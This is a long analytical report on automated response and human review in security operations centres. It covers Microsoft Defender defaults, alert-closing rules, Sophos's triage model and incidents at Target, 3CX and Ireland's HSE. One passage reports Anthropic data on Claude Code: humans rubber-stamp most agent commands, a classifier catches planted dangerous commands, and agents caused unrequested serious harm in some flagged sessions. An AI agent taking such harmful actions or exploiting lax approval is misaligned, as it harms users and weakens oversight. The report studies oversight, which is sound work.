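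Under the old default, an action appears on a Pending tab. If nobody responds within seven days, it expires, which has the same effect as a rejection, so the malicious file stays on the computer. Under full automation, the new default, the completed action appears on a History tab, and an administrator can undo it for one computer or the whole organization. If nobody opens that tab, the file stays removed.

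Microsoft kept the word "approved" for automated actions. Under full automation, israelcohen writes, an action "will be approved automatically", so a count of approved actions may be no evidence of what people did. Expired actions can mislead in the other direction, because a SOC that counts them as rejections would treat actions nobody looked at as ones an analyst considered and rejected.

Defender also has two intermediate settings. One requires approval only for files in core folders, such as the Windows directory, and the other requires it for files anywhere outside temporary folders. Both use a file's location as a rough guide to how much damage a mistaken removal could do. A SOC could use them to have its analysts review only the riskiest removals.

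### Whether full automation removed more malware

israelcohen justified the change by citing more accurate detection, better infrastructure and the new option to undo actions. The post also describes thousands of cases in which fully automated customers contained threats while others remained at high risk because approvals took so long. This is plausible, but the post does not say how long approvals took, or how many requests people approved, rejected or allowed to expire. Those figures would have shown much more about human review.

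The post's main statistic is that organizations using full automation had 40 percent more "high-confidence malware samples" removed than those using less automation. Automation probably caused some of that difference, since a file stays in place if nobody approves its removal. But customers chose their own settings or kept the default they started with, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If the fully automated customers had 40 percent more computers on average, they could have removed 40 percent more malware even if the setting made no difference. They may also have faced more attacks. On the other hand, if they had better defenses elsewhere, less malware would have reached their computers, and the comparison would understate the benefit of automation.

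The comparison group is also unclear. "Lower levels of automation" could include customers who had turned automated investigation off, for whom the feature would have removed nothing. A comparison with those customers would be weak evidence about the value of an approval step. The figure also leaves out harmless files that the software removed by mistake.

Microsoft's change of default on August 16, 2020 offered a better test, because customers who joined in the week before and the week after got different defaults but were probably similar in most other respects. Comparing the two groups on malware removed per computer and number of actions undone would have come much closer to measuring the effect of the default. Microsoft was instead still repeating the 40 percent figure in its documentation in about 2024, and still attributing it to data from "the past year".

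### Containment without approval

Removing a file affects one computer, but Microsoft has also automated actions that can stop a person from working. Automatic attack disruption, which Microsoft (2025) dates to 2023, combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud services into a single incident and identifies which accounts and devices the attacker controls. It then disables the accounts or blocks the devices' communications while the attack is still under way.

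According to Microsoft's setup instructions, attack disruption does not wait for approval, even on computers where file removals do. Defender could therefore cut off an entire computer without approval from an administrator who had insisted on approving every file removal. The administrator can exclude particular accounts, addresses or groups of devices, although Microsoft advises against it. To opt out completely, an organization has to open a support case and give a reason, according to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*.

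Microsoft justifies acting without approval by citing the precision of its detections. Its documentation gives a figure of 99 percent or higher for containment actions, while its blog post *The agentic SOC* gives a "99.99% confidence rating". If Defender took 30,000 containment actions in a month, 99 percent precision would mean about 300 mistakes and 99.99 percent would mean three. Microsoft also relies partly on machine learning to classify detections as right or wrong, so it could miss mistakes that those models and its detectors both make. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), an unsigned blog post, notes that the 99 percent is a target for detectors and that Microsoft has not published overall false-positive rates.

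In May 2026 Microsoft added automatic device isolation as a preview feature. The earlier containment action made other computers block contact with a suspect device. Isolation cuts the device off from almost everything except Microsoft's security service. So far it applies only to employees' workstations.

Microsoft describes a case at QNET, a direct-selling company, in which a user opened a malicious file that used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more malicious code. Defender raised two alerts at 9:23:20, decided to isolate the computer at 9:25:02, and finished isolating it at 9:25:28, 128 seconds after the alerts. Nobody in the SOC had to act. The software's analysis took most of that time. Waiting a minute for a person's approval would have made the response about half as long again, and an approver in a meeting could have added an hour.

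The case shows how fast the software can act, but not how much harm a delay would have caused. The 128 seconds are also counted from the first alert. Microsoft says in one part of its account that the user opened the file between 8:30 and 9:22, but another part suggests about 9:23, so the intruder may have had much longer than 128 seconds.

Since 2025, Microsoft has also been adding "predictive shielding", which restricts accounts and devices that an attacker might use next. These actions are harder to review afterward than responses to a takeover that has already happened, because an analyst cannot easily check whether an intruder would have taken over the account.

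### Alerts that disappear unless an administrator objects

Microsoft also announced in *Upcoming Changes to Entra Identity Protection Alert Settings in Defender XDR* (2025) that, from December 11, 2025, Defender would by default show only high-risk alerts from the company's sign-in protection service. If that service rated the Lisbon sign-in as medium risk, an analyst working from the default Defender queue would no longer see an alert about it.

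The next step was built-in rules that handle alerts automatically unless an administrator turns them off. Microsoft's *New Built-in Alert Tuning Rules optimize your incident and alert queues* (2026), dated January 28, announced 12 rules for informational and low-severity email alerts. The rules took effect on February 5, so administrators who relied on the notice had eight days to object beforehand, though they could also turn the rules off later. Six more rules, for alerts about computers, took effect on February 18 (Microsoft, 2026).

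Some of the suppressed alerts are administrative, such as a reminder that a blocked-sender entry is about to expire. Others concern emails that users reported as malware or phishing, or malicious files that the software removed after delivery. For some types of alert, Defender runs an automated investigation and returns the alert to the queue if it finds something that needs attention. Some of the rules for computers instead turn an alert into a "behavior", a record that analysts can search for but does not enter the queue.

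From October 12, 2026, after six weeks' notice, Microsoft applied the same treatment to data loss alerts, which warn that someone may be sending confidential information outside the organization. The alerts still appear in a separate Microsoft portal, but a SOC that relied on the main queue has to turn the rule off or remember to check that portal.

These rules probably help many SOCs. In *Microsoft is auto-closing your alerts*, a newsletter for security practitioners, Adversary Lab (2026) welcomed the reduction in noise but objected that "Microsoft chose which alerts to close, not you." It singled out the alerts about emails removed after delivery, which some SOCs use to track their response to attacks.

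The objection matters for oversight because nobody at the SOC judges the individual alert, and possibly nobody there chose the rule that closed it. An administrator who reads the notice and keeps the rules has chosen them, but the settings would look the same if the administrator had never seen the notice.

### Automatic closing in a working SOC

Microsoft's notices give no error rates for these rules. Sophos, which runs security operations for customers, has published figures for a system that closes alerts in its own SOC. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) reports that the system processed about 3.1 million alerts over six months and closed 61 percent of them before an analyst saw them.

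The system predicts what an analyst would do with an alert from what analysts did with similar ones. For each type of alert, it calculates an investigation rate:

investigation rate = alerts that analysts investigated ÷ alerts that analysts resolved

The system calculates this over the last one, seven and 30 days, for the customer and for all customers together. It does the same for the accounts and machines named in the alert, and records how long ago that type of alert last appeared. A machine learning model uses these figures to estimate the probability that an analyst would investigate the alert. If the probability is below a threshold, the system closes the alert.

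For example, if analysts investigated only two of a customer's last 100 alerts about unusual sign-ins, the next such alert would probably get a low score. If they had just confirmed an attack on the employee account in that alert, the score would be higher.

The 61 percent of alerts that the system closed comes to about 1.9 million. Even at one minute each, reading them would take about 31,500 hours, roughly the work of 30 full-time analysts for six months. The remaining alerts were also more likely to matter. In the data that Turcotte and colleagues used to develop the system, analysts investigated 34 percent of the alerts that reached them. If they had also received the alerts the system closed, the share would have been about 13 percent.

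Sophos measures the system's mistakes by sending analysts a sample of the alerts that the system would otherwise have closed, drawn from every category. Turcotte and colleagues put the false negative rate at 1.36 percent, which they calculate amounts to less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. By the usual definition, that rate means the system closed about 14 of every 1,000 alerts that deserved an investigation.

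Across all customers, if 13 percent of the 3.1 million alerts deserved an investigation, the system wrongly closed about 5,700 that did, or one in every 330 alerts it closed. Most of these mistakes probably did little harm, because an attack often raises several alerts. In all but two of the cases that Turcotte and colleagues knew about, the same attack also raised alerts that the system handled correctly. Two is a minimum, since they could count only mistakes that turned up in the sample or that someone reported later.

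The system missed both attacks because analysts had mislabeled earlier alerts. If tired analysts routinely dismiss one kind of alert, the system learns to close it, and its mistakes then look like agreement with experts. Reviewing a sample may not expose the problem, because the reviewers could have the same habit. Sophos excludes the system's own closures from its training data, so the system does not learn directly from its own verdicts. Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts' labels and to verdicts that several analysts share.

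They also defend the 1.36 percent by arguing that people make more mistakes as alert volume grows. The argument is reasonable, but the figure cannot be used to test it because the figure depends on analysts' verdicts being correct. A test would require alerts whose true cause the researchers already knew.

Human judgment still shapes this system. Analysts train it, a manager or engineer chooses how many missed alerts to tolerate, and other analysts check the sample. But for most alerts, no person decides whether to close them.

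### Speed and reversibility

The best argument for acting before a person approves is that the person may respond too late. Microsoft warns that ransomware, which locks an organization's files until it pays, can encrypt an entire network in under an hour, and reports that attack disruption stops attacks like ransomware in an average of three minutes. In the earlier queueing example, an alert waited 45 minutes on average when the analyst was busy 90 percent of the time. The database attack in Illinois began at night and ran for about three and a half hours before an analyst stopped it.

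High precision strengthens the case for reviewing actions after they run. If 99 of every 100 containment actions are correct, requiring approval first can prevent at most one mistake and will delay 99 correct responses. If each delay lasts half an hour, attackers gain nearly 50 hours in total. Approvers would also reject some correct actions, as analysts rejected some correct malicious verdicts in Microsoft's phishing trial. At 80 percent precision, prior approval could prevent up to 20 mistakes per 100 actions and would be much easier to justify.

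The argument also depends on people being able to reverse mistakes easily. An administrator can restore a file or re-enable an account, but cannot give back the lost working hours, and some automated responses have caused serious disruption before anyone could intervene. The reversal itself may also be difficult. According to trackr.live, Microsoft warns that if a computer sends all its traffic through a VPN, it cannot reach the Defender service once isolated, so an operator may be unable to release it remotely. The post recommends that business managers, rather than the SOC alone, decide which devices the software must never isolate, such as a tablet in an operating room.

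The consequences of neglect vary between these arrangements:

| Arrangement | Before a person looks | If nobody ever looks |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for file removal | The file stays | The request expires and the file stays |
| Automatic file removal | The software removes the file | The file stays removed |
| Automatic device isolation | The computer is offline | The isolation ends after a set time |
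| Automatic alert closing | The alert is out of the queue | Any attack behind it continues |

iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* describes a time limit on isolation. The limit protects employees when a computer is isolated by mistake and nobody notices, but it could also reconnect a compromised computer before the SOC has dealt with the intruder.

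Anyone can easily reopen a wrongly closed alert, but someone has to notice the mistake first. Users complain when their computer is wrongly disconnected, while no one complains about a closed alert. An option to undo therefore protects much better against false positives than against false negatives, unless the SOC also samples closed alerts, as Sophos does.

### How often people approve or undo

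Published undo rates would help show whether people use the controls they still have, though they would be as hard to interpret as override rates. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains how to release a device or re-enable an account, but does not give the share of actions that customers reverse. Sophos's 1.36 percent measures the software's mistakes, not how often reviewers catch them.

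Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of Claude Code, its AI agent for writing and running software, approve 97 percent of the commands the agent asks to run but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval. Claude Code is only an analogue for a SOC, but the decision is similar because the agent proposes a command and waits for a person to allow it.

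The 97 percent alone does not show that users are rubber-stamping requests, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users may also reject plans because they want something different rather than because they have found a danger. But many users have chosen to see fewer requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the permission checks.

Anthropic got better evidence from a test with planted errors. It paid 1,053 testers to use the agent for coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0 percent). The testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6 percent.

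Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This fits the idea that repetition reduces attention, but testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests, which would exaggerate the decline.

Anthropic then made the classifier the default for most individual and team subscribers from August 14, 2026. As Microsoft had with Defender, it changed the default after finding fault with human approval, and customers could change it back. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, Anthropic also reports serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those using the classifier. Like Microsoft's 40 percent figure, this comparison is weakened because people chose which mode to use. The planted-error test avoids that problem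 because the classifier and the testers judged the same commands.

The 13.6 percent figure does not apply directly to security analysts, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Analysts are also trained to recognize attacks and may spend several minutes approving an account block, whereas a developer can face hundreds of permission requests a day. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The decline with repetition is more likely to apply to analysts, especially in a SOC that asks the same few people for hundreds of approvals per shift.

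## Incidents involving ignored alerts and mistaken automated responses

Anthropic's testers could approve a dangerous command without harming anyone, but an organization that dismisses a correct warning during a real attack can lose millions of customer records or months of work. Real incidents are harder to interpret than tests because usually nobody recorded what the analysts looked at, and investigators already know which alert mattered. In three of the four cases below, security software detected an attack and people failed to stop it in time. In the fourth, the software caused the damage. None of the four cases involved an AI agent that judges alerts.

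### Target, 2013

In November 2013, intruders used a heating and refrigeration contractor's password to get into the network of Target, a US retailer. They put malware on its cash registers to copy customers' card details. On Saturday, November 30, they installed more malware on a Target server to send those details out of the company, and a FireEye detection tool raised an alert. Bloomberg Businessweek (2014), which interviewed more than ten former Target employees, reported that a monitoring team in Bangalore flagged the alert to Target's SOC in Minneapolis, which did not react. More alerts, all at the highest level of urgency, followed as the intruders installed new versions of the malware. Target's antivirus software had also flagged the server.

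Attackers began transferring card details out of Target's network on December 2. Target learned of the theft, which affected about 40 million payment cards, from the Justice Department ten days later.

However, a Target spokeswoman quoted in Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms* said that the security team evaluated the activity it saw and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up". Mulligan (2014), then Target's chief financial officer, gave the US Senate a similar account in *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*. "Evaluated" could mean anything from a glance to an hour's work. If this account is right, Target's analysts dismissed the warning rather than overlooked it. Extra staff can help with alerts that nobody opens, but they may dismiss an alert for the same reasons as their colleagues.

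There is only thin evidence that alert fatigue played a part in the 2013 Target breach, though people often cite it as an example. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which its majority staff compiled from press reports and expert analyses, suggests that Target employees could have taken the alert for a false positive "if the system was frequently alarming". The committee staff did not know how often the system raised alarms, but the alert did have an unhelpful generic name, "malware.binary". In *Target Breach*, an analyst at the research firm Forrester asked how many other alerts the SOC was getting and warned against judging it with hindsight.

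Mulligan testified that Target logged more than a billion activities a day, and that software narrowed these to a few hundred events for the SOC, which opened dozens of cases. If each event took five minutes, three analysts on every shift could have looked at them all. However, these figures are averages and may not describe the weekend after Thanksgiving. They also come from a company that faced more than 90 lawsuits.

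Other explanations fit at least as well. Target was still rolling out the FireEye tool, and two people familiar with the company's security operations told Businessweek that the staff may have distrusted it. The SOC manager's post had also been vacant since October.

FireEye's tool could delete malware automatically, but Target's security team had turned that function off, according to two people who audited the tool's performance. The security chief of another FireEye customer told Businessweek that this was not unusual, because teams want "that last decision point". At Target, the malware therefore stayed in place while nobody acted.

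Businessweek concluded that automatic deletion or a prompt response would have stopped the theft, but it was probably too confident about deletion. Most of the registers already had the card-copying malware, and the intruders may have installed as many as five versions on the server, so they could have kept trying until one got through. An investigation would have had a better chance of stopping the theft, because the malware contained the user names and passwords for the outside servers where the stolen data would be stored until the intruders collected it, and Target had about two days before any data left.

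### 3CX, 2023

3CX makes an app for phone calls over the internet and counts 600,000 companies as customers. By March 2023, attackers had inserted malicious code into official versions of the app. One infected copy had a valid 3CX signature dated March 3, according to BleepingComputer's *Hackers compromise 3CX desktop app in a supply chain attack* (2023).

On March 22, security software from SentinelOne began flagging the behavior of 3CX's app on customers' computers. Goodin (2023) reported in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* that a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether anyone else was seeing this. 3CX's support staff called it a potential false positive. On March 29, three security companies publicly warned that the app was compromised.

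3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, denied that the company had ignored the alerts. Galea wrote in an email to The Register, excerpted in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), that 3CX had checked the app on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus products. The scan found nothing, so 3CX considered the alert a false positive. It checked again a few days later and got the same result.

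3CX reviewed the alert twice and was wrong both times, probably because it chose the wrong test. SentinelOne's software had reacted to what the app did when it ran. Antivirus scans rely heavily on recognizing malicious files, and these files were new and had a valid signature. The main program was also only the first stage of the attack and loaded two other malicious files, according to *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*, a government advisory from NCSC Ireland. If 3CX scanned only the main program, it may have missed the most clearly malicious parts. Repeating the scan added little, and 3CX could have learned more by asking SentinelOne what the app had done or by comparing the released files with its own source code.

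Galea added that such alerts are "not unusual for VoIP apps", meaning apps for internet calls. This is the base-rate argument applied to one kind of app. Of the four cases, this is the clearest sign that earlier false alarms affected a verdict. But the staff did check, so it doesn't suggest exhaustion or overload. They seem to have given too little weight to how a mistake would affect hundreds of thousands of customers.

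Responsibility was also divided between 3CX and its customers. Customers saw the alerts but did not know how the app had been built, so asking the company was sensible. 3CX knew how the app should work, but the alerts were on its customers' computers. An analyst at a customer's SOC who read the support team's reply would have had a reasonable basis for closing the alert.

A better check on March 22 could have warned customers up to a week sooner. It would not have prevented the original compromise.

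### Ireland's health service, 2021

The best-documented case is the ransomware attack on the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services. The HSE's board commissioned a review from PwC, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), which drew on internal documents and interviews. The attack began on March 18, 2021, when an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet. Several warnings followed over the next eight weeks.

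| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| March 31 | Antivirus software detects two tools common in ransomware attacks on the employee's computer | The software is set only to monitor, so the tools keep running |
| May 7 | The software detects one of them, Cobalt Strike, on six servers | The HSE does not notice until its security provider emails on May 12 |
| May 10 | A hospital asks its own provider about Cobalt Strike alerts | The provider says the risk is low |
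| May 12 | The HSE's provider escalates alerts on two servers, and a second hospital reports an intrusion | The HSE runs the scans that the provider requested |
| May 13 | The provider reports unhandled threats on at least 16 systems | The HSE's security team asks for the servers to be restarted |

The HSE also investigated the second hospital's report on May 13 and concluded that the attack had come from the hospital, when it had come from the HSE. At about 1 a.m. the next day, the attacker set off the ransomware. The HSE shut down all its systems, many staff went back to pen and paper, and recovery took more than four months.

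From May 12 onward, HSE staff read and responded to each warning but treated the warnings as routine IT problems. The alerts might still have appeared in a log as handled. PwC found that the staff lacked the expertise to understand what Cobalt Strike on several servers meant. The HSE also had no process for escalating a security incident, and it did not call in the outside response service it had under contract.

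The HSE had about 15 full-time security staff, two of them students, for an organization with more than 70,000 devices. No single person was responsible for cybersecurity, and the HSE had no trained analysts to monitor its antivirus alerts. PwC does not blame the number of alerts, and alert fatigue would not explain why they were missed, because nobody was assigned to read them.

At the first hospital, antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike on two machines but failed to quarantine the files. The hospital's provider called the risk low because it mistakenly thought the software had dealt with the threat. Checking the two machines might have revealed the error, and the hospital was among those the ransomware hit. The provider's advice is the closest example of automation bias in these incidents. One of the analysts tested by Moosmann and colleagues similarly assumed that a blocked action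 needed no further investigation.

By comparison, two organizations that acted on signs of the same attack limited or avoided encryption. Ireland's Department of Health received a warning from its own provider on May 13. It contacted the national cybersecurity center and brought in specialists, who installed a better detection tool on most of its systems. The tool blocked the ransomware on nearly all of those systems. The second hospital, which had reported the intrusion to the HSE, also called in specialists, reset 4,500 passwords and escaped encryption.

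PwC thinks a similar response would probably have prevented most of the damage at the HSE. This is persuasive because the same attacker was involved in the same week, although responding would have been harder at the HSE, where the attacker was already on so many servers. The department and the hospital did not need to review every alert perfectly, as long as someone took one alert seriously and knew whom to call.

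### Shortcuts deleted by Microsoft Defender, 2023

On January 13, 2023, an update to Microsoft's security software began deleting harmless files. The fault was in a rule meant to stop macros, small programs inside Office documents, from calling certain Windows functions. According to Microsoft's own account, *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023), the new detection logic was incorrect and mostly matched shortcuts, the small files that open a program from the Start menu or taskbar. The programs stayed installed, but users who relied on the shortcuts could no longer open them the usual way.

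The fault affected only customers who had installed the update and set the rule to block. Microsoft first advised customers to switch the rule to audit mode, which records matches without acting on them, and then released a corrected update. Microsoft said this update did not restore the deleted shortcuts, so administrators had to recreate them by following separate instructions. AppRiver (2023), a reseller that passed on Microsoft's notices, describes a recovery script that went through several versions.

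No one at the affected organizations approved the individual deletions. An administrator had allowed the rule to block what it matched, but that was before Microsoft changed what the rule matched.

An approval step might have helped. A company with 1,000 computers and 30 shortcuts on each could have received 30,000 requests, too many to read, but anyone who read the first ten would probably have noticed that the software was trying to delete the shortcut to an ordinary program. Even a cursory review can catch a mistake that repeats thousands of times, provided that the reviewer doesn't approve the whole batch unread. A single wrongly closed alert is harder to catch this way because there is no repetition to reveal the mistake.

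Testing each update on a few computers first would have required much less attention, but it would have delayed protection against new attacks for the rest.

Audit mode has the same drawback, because it records threats without blocking them and relies on someone to read the records. Customers who used it for this rule kept their shortcuts. But the HSE's antivirus software was in a similar mode on March 31, 2021, when it detected the attacker's tools and let them run. Blocking them might have forced the attacker to start again, six weeks before the ransomware attack.

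### Alert fatigue and other explanations

Investigators would need to know how many alerts the analysts had received, how many were real, and whether the same analysts had once examined similar alerts more carefully before they could attribute a missed warning to alert fatigue. The public evidence on these cases is not that detailed, and it supports other explanations better.

| Explanation | Target | 3CX | HSE |
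|---|---|---|---|
| Alert fatigue | Possible, but mostly speculation | Past false alarms influenced the verdict, with no sign of overload | Little evidence |
| Too few or unskilled staff | The SOC had no manager | Unclear | Strong evidence |
| Unclear responsibility | Possible, with teams in two countries | Customers and the company each saw part of the problem | Strong evidence |
| Poor tools or tests | The tool worked, but staff may have distrusted it | The scan was a poor test of the alert | Strong evidence |

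Fewer alerts might have helped Target if its analysts were overloaded, but would have done little for the HSE, where Cobalt Strike on six servers went unnoticed for five days because nobody was watching. Better detection would not have been enough at the HSE either, because its antivirus software had already correctly identified the attacker's tools. The HSE needed people who could act on those detections, or software with permission to act for them.

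More than one explanation for an ignored alert can be true. A SOC without a manager may leave noisy rules in place for months, and its analysts may learn to ignore the alerts they produce. After a breach, an investigator might blame alert fatigue after interviewing the analysts, or the lack of a manager after reading the staffing records.

### Which incidents become public

Investigators write reports about failures because there is usually nothing to investigate when an analyst correctly dismisses a false alarm or software blocks an attack. If Target's SOC received 300 events a day, it judged about 110,000 in a year, and the public knows about only a handful of them. Those few show that a serious mistake was possible, but they can't be used to estimate how often the analysts were wrong.

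These incidents also can't show that dismissing alerts causes breaches. Suppose 90 of 100 breached companies had dismissed an urgent alert in the month before. If 90 of 100 companies without a breach had done the same, the dismissals would not explain the breaches. A proper comparison needs records from organizations that weren't breached, and they have little reason to publish them. We know how the Department of Health responded mainly because the attack succeeded at a related organization. Accounts of successful defenses often come from vendors, such as Microsoft's account of isolating a computer at QNET, and vendors can choose their best cases.

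Many wrongly dismissed alerts probably never come to light, since companies often learn of breaches from outsiders. At the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on Target, chairman John D. Rockefeller IV said that federal agents had notified more than 3,000 companies of intrusions in the previous year, and that many more breaches never became known (hearing record, *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*, published 2015). Businessweek cited a Verizon study in which companies discovered only 31 percent of breaches through their own monitoring, and retailers only 5 percent.

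The cases above, in which people missed attacks and software deleted harmless files, distort the comparison between the two because some errors are easier to notice than others. Users notice deleted shortcuts, but attacks that software wrongly dismisses are at least as likely to stay hidden as those an analyst dismisses. The cases could therefore make people seem too relaxed and software too aggressive.

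If an AI agent wrongly closed an alert and an analyst approved the closure, the mistake would be especially hard to reconstruct, because the ticket might show only the analyst's name and the word "benign". Investigators would need the AI's original verdict, the evidence it presented and a record of what the analyst opened before agreeing. Those records would also have to survive the attack. At the HSE, the ransomware encrypted the server that collected the antivirus alerts, so investigators could not establish which warnings had reached the central console before the attack.

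## Ways to keep human review effective and how they have been tested

Staff at 3CX and the HSE examined warnings about real attacks and drew the wrong conclusions, so simply having more time might not have helped them. They needed a better way to check the warnings, or a colleague who did not share their assumptions. Researchers have tested a few remedies with working analysts. The evidence for other remedies comes from outside security or from experiments on AI models.

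### Structured investigations

An analyst who has closed hundreds of similar alerts may look for one familiar sign and stop there. A structured procedure requires the analyst to collect several kinds of evidence before deciding. *‘Give Me Structure’* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) describes a 13-step procedure developed with senior analysts at a commercial SOC in the Netherlands. The steps cover how specific the detection rule is, the alert's history, other alerts around the same time, the affected machine's logs, and any sign that the attack succeeded.

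Ten junior analysts at the SOC then judged 80 alerts each in a copy of their normal working environment. Five had training in the procedure and recorded what they found at each step, while the other five worked as usual. Among the alerts that a senior analyst had also labeled, the trained group recognized 89 percent of those that came from attacks, and the other group recognized 66 percent. Both groups got 95 percent of the harmless alerts right.

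Some of the mistakes show how the procedure helped. One analyst working without it dismissed real botnet traffic because the connection had only ten packets, below the 50-packet cut-off the SOC used for a different type of attack. Two analysts dismissed another real alert, which came from a rule known for false alarms. Analysts following the procedure noticed that the same address appeared in a second suspicious alert. One of them said such alerts were "never interesting for us" but escalated this one anyway.

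The share of correct verdicts rose from 82 percent without the procedure to 92 percent with it. Kersten and colleagues write that the procedure made analysts 2.5 times more likely to be accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds and makes the improvement sound larger than it is. The study was also small, and the groups were not random, because the first five recruits got the procedure and the next five did not. Without the procedure, two analysts scored 90 percent, the same as three of those with it, and the two weakest scored 70 and 75 percent. The procedure may therefore mostly help weaker analysts catch up.

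The procedure also creates more work for senior staff, because analysts who had it escalated 67 of their 400 alerts, compared with 47 in the other group. Kersten and colleagues did not measure how long the investigations took, but nobody could complete 13 steps in the half minute that some SOCs have for each alert.

A tool can do some of those steps for the analyst. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) built the procedure into the SOC's alert console, with a tool that looks up simple facts automatically, offers prepared searches and has a checkbox for each step. They compared 36 investigations by four junior analysts using the tool with earlier investigations by five analysts without it. On attack alerts, analysts with the tool always checked the alert's history or related alerts, while the earlier group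 did so half the time. Analysts with the tool also needed a median of 5.5 actions to investigate an attack alert, compared with 8 in the earlier study.

The tool did not reduce the number of actions on harmless alerts, which make up most of a SOC's work. Analysts could also tick the checkboxes without paying attention, just as Bainbridge's plant operators filled in logs without noticing the numbers. This study was unlikely to reveal that problem because the analysts were explaining each step aloud to a researcher.

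### Showing evidence and hiding the verdict

Software can help an analyst find evidence without offering a verdict that the analyst might accept too easily. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested software that selects the most relevant facts about an alert. The 13 participants were not SOC analysts, and only one had used an intrusion detection system. They classified 65 percent of alerts correctly when they saw every available fact and 87 percent when they saw only the facts the software selected. They also took about a quarter less time with the selected facts.

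When participants could also restore the facts that the software had left out, accuracy returned to 65 percent. They may have been tired, because that condition always came last. Extra information can also distract people who don't know how to use it, so an experienced analyst might have benefited from the same option.

No group saw a recommendation, so the experiment does not show that evidence is safer than a recommendation. The two are also hard to separate, because the display showed how strongly each fact counted for or against each type of attack, and participants could treat the best-supported type as the software's answer. Software that selects evidence can also mislead people by leaving something out. To test for this, a SOC could remove the decisive record from the selection and see whether analysts look for it.

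Another option is to show the AI's verdict only after the analyst has recorded their own. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarizes research on such "cognitive forcing". In one-off decisions, withholding the AI's answer or asking people to commit to an answer first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. However, three such interventions failed in a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Explanations helped only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

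In Bono's phishing trial, the control group caught 83 percent of the mislabeled attacks without seeing a verdict, while analysts who saw the misleading verdict caught 54 percent. Analysts who decide before seeing a verdict would start from the same position as the control group, but they might still change their answers once they saw it. A SOC could guard against this by keeping the first answer and sending any disagreement to a colleague.

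This arrangement gives up most of the time AI saves, because the analyst investigates every alert from the beginning. It therefore suits a sample of alerts, or a few especially important ones, better than the whole queue.

### Planted errors

Airports have used planted threats for decades. Software inserts an image of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener has to flag it. The software then reveals that the threat was artificial and records whether the screener caught it. The planted images give practice and feedback to screeners who might otherwise work for years without seeing a bomb. They also make threats appear more often, which should reduce screeners' tendency to miss things they almost never see.

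Planting a convincing fake attack takes more work in a SOC than in screening, because a screener judges one picture, while an analyst may search several logs and the attack has to appear in all of them. For their experiment, Kersten and colleagues replayed recordings of real malware traffic through the SOC's detection system. They changed the victims' addresses to match the customer's network and routed requests through the customer's actual name servers. To avoid conflicts with other data, they used only addresses that belonged to no real machine. An analyst who looked up a victim's past activity might therefore have found none, a clue that the attack was fake.

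Planting test attacks in a live queue carries other risks. The SOC has to keep an analyst who correctly flags a planted attack from disconnecting a real server in response. If tests are common, an analyst may also mistake a real attack for a test. A coordinator who knows about each test and reveals it as soon as the analyst responds would reduce both risks.

The results take time to accumulate. Suppose a SOC plants one wrong benign verdict a week and analysts catch 25 of the first 30. That is a catch rate of 83 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 66 to 93 percent. After seven months, the SOC would know that its analysts were not approving every verdict automatically, but only roughly how much they missed. Planting several errors a week would give a more precise estimate sooner and give analysts more practice.

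### How many closed alerts to audit

Security teams can plant errors to test how well reviewers catch mistakes, and audit a random sample of closed alerts to check whether the software missed any attacks. An audit that finds no missed attacks is reassuring only if the sample is large enough and the reviewers are good enough at spotting attacks.

Let e be the share of closed alerts that were real attacks, d the share of such errors that reviewers catch, and n the number of closed alerts they examine at random. The chance that one examined alert reveals an error is e × d, so the chance that none of them does is

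(1 − e × d)^n

The 95 percent upper limit is the value of e for which this chance is 5 percent. For small error rates, it is approximately

e = 3 ÷ (n × d)

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If reviewers who miss nothing examine 300 closed alerts and find no errors, the error rate is probably no higher than 1 percent.

That is a weak guarantee for a SOC that closes thousands of alerts a day. In the earlier example of AI triage, about 0.1 percent of closed alerts were real attacks. If the AI recognized only half of all attacks, that share would rise to about 0.9 percent, still below the 1 percent limit. The table shows how often an audit of 300 alerts closed by this failing AI would find no errors. The two lower catch rates come from Bono's trial, without and with a misleading benign verdict.

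| Share of errors reviewers catch | Upper limit after 300 alerts with no errors found | Chance that the failing AI passes | Alerts needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 6% | 3,000 |
| 83% | 1.2% | 10% | about 3,600 |
| 54% | 1.9% | 23% | about 5,600 |

Hiding the AI's verdict from the auditors could therefore make an audit much more informative. Examining 3,600 alerts at five minutes each would still take 300 hours. A large SOC could spread that over a few months, but by then the AI or the attackers' methods might have changed. The problem is harder at much higher alert volumes.

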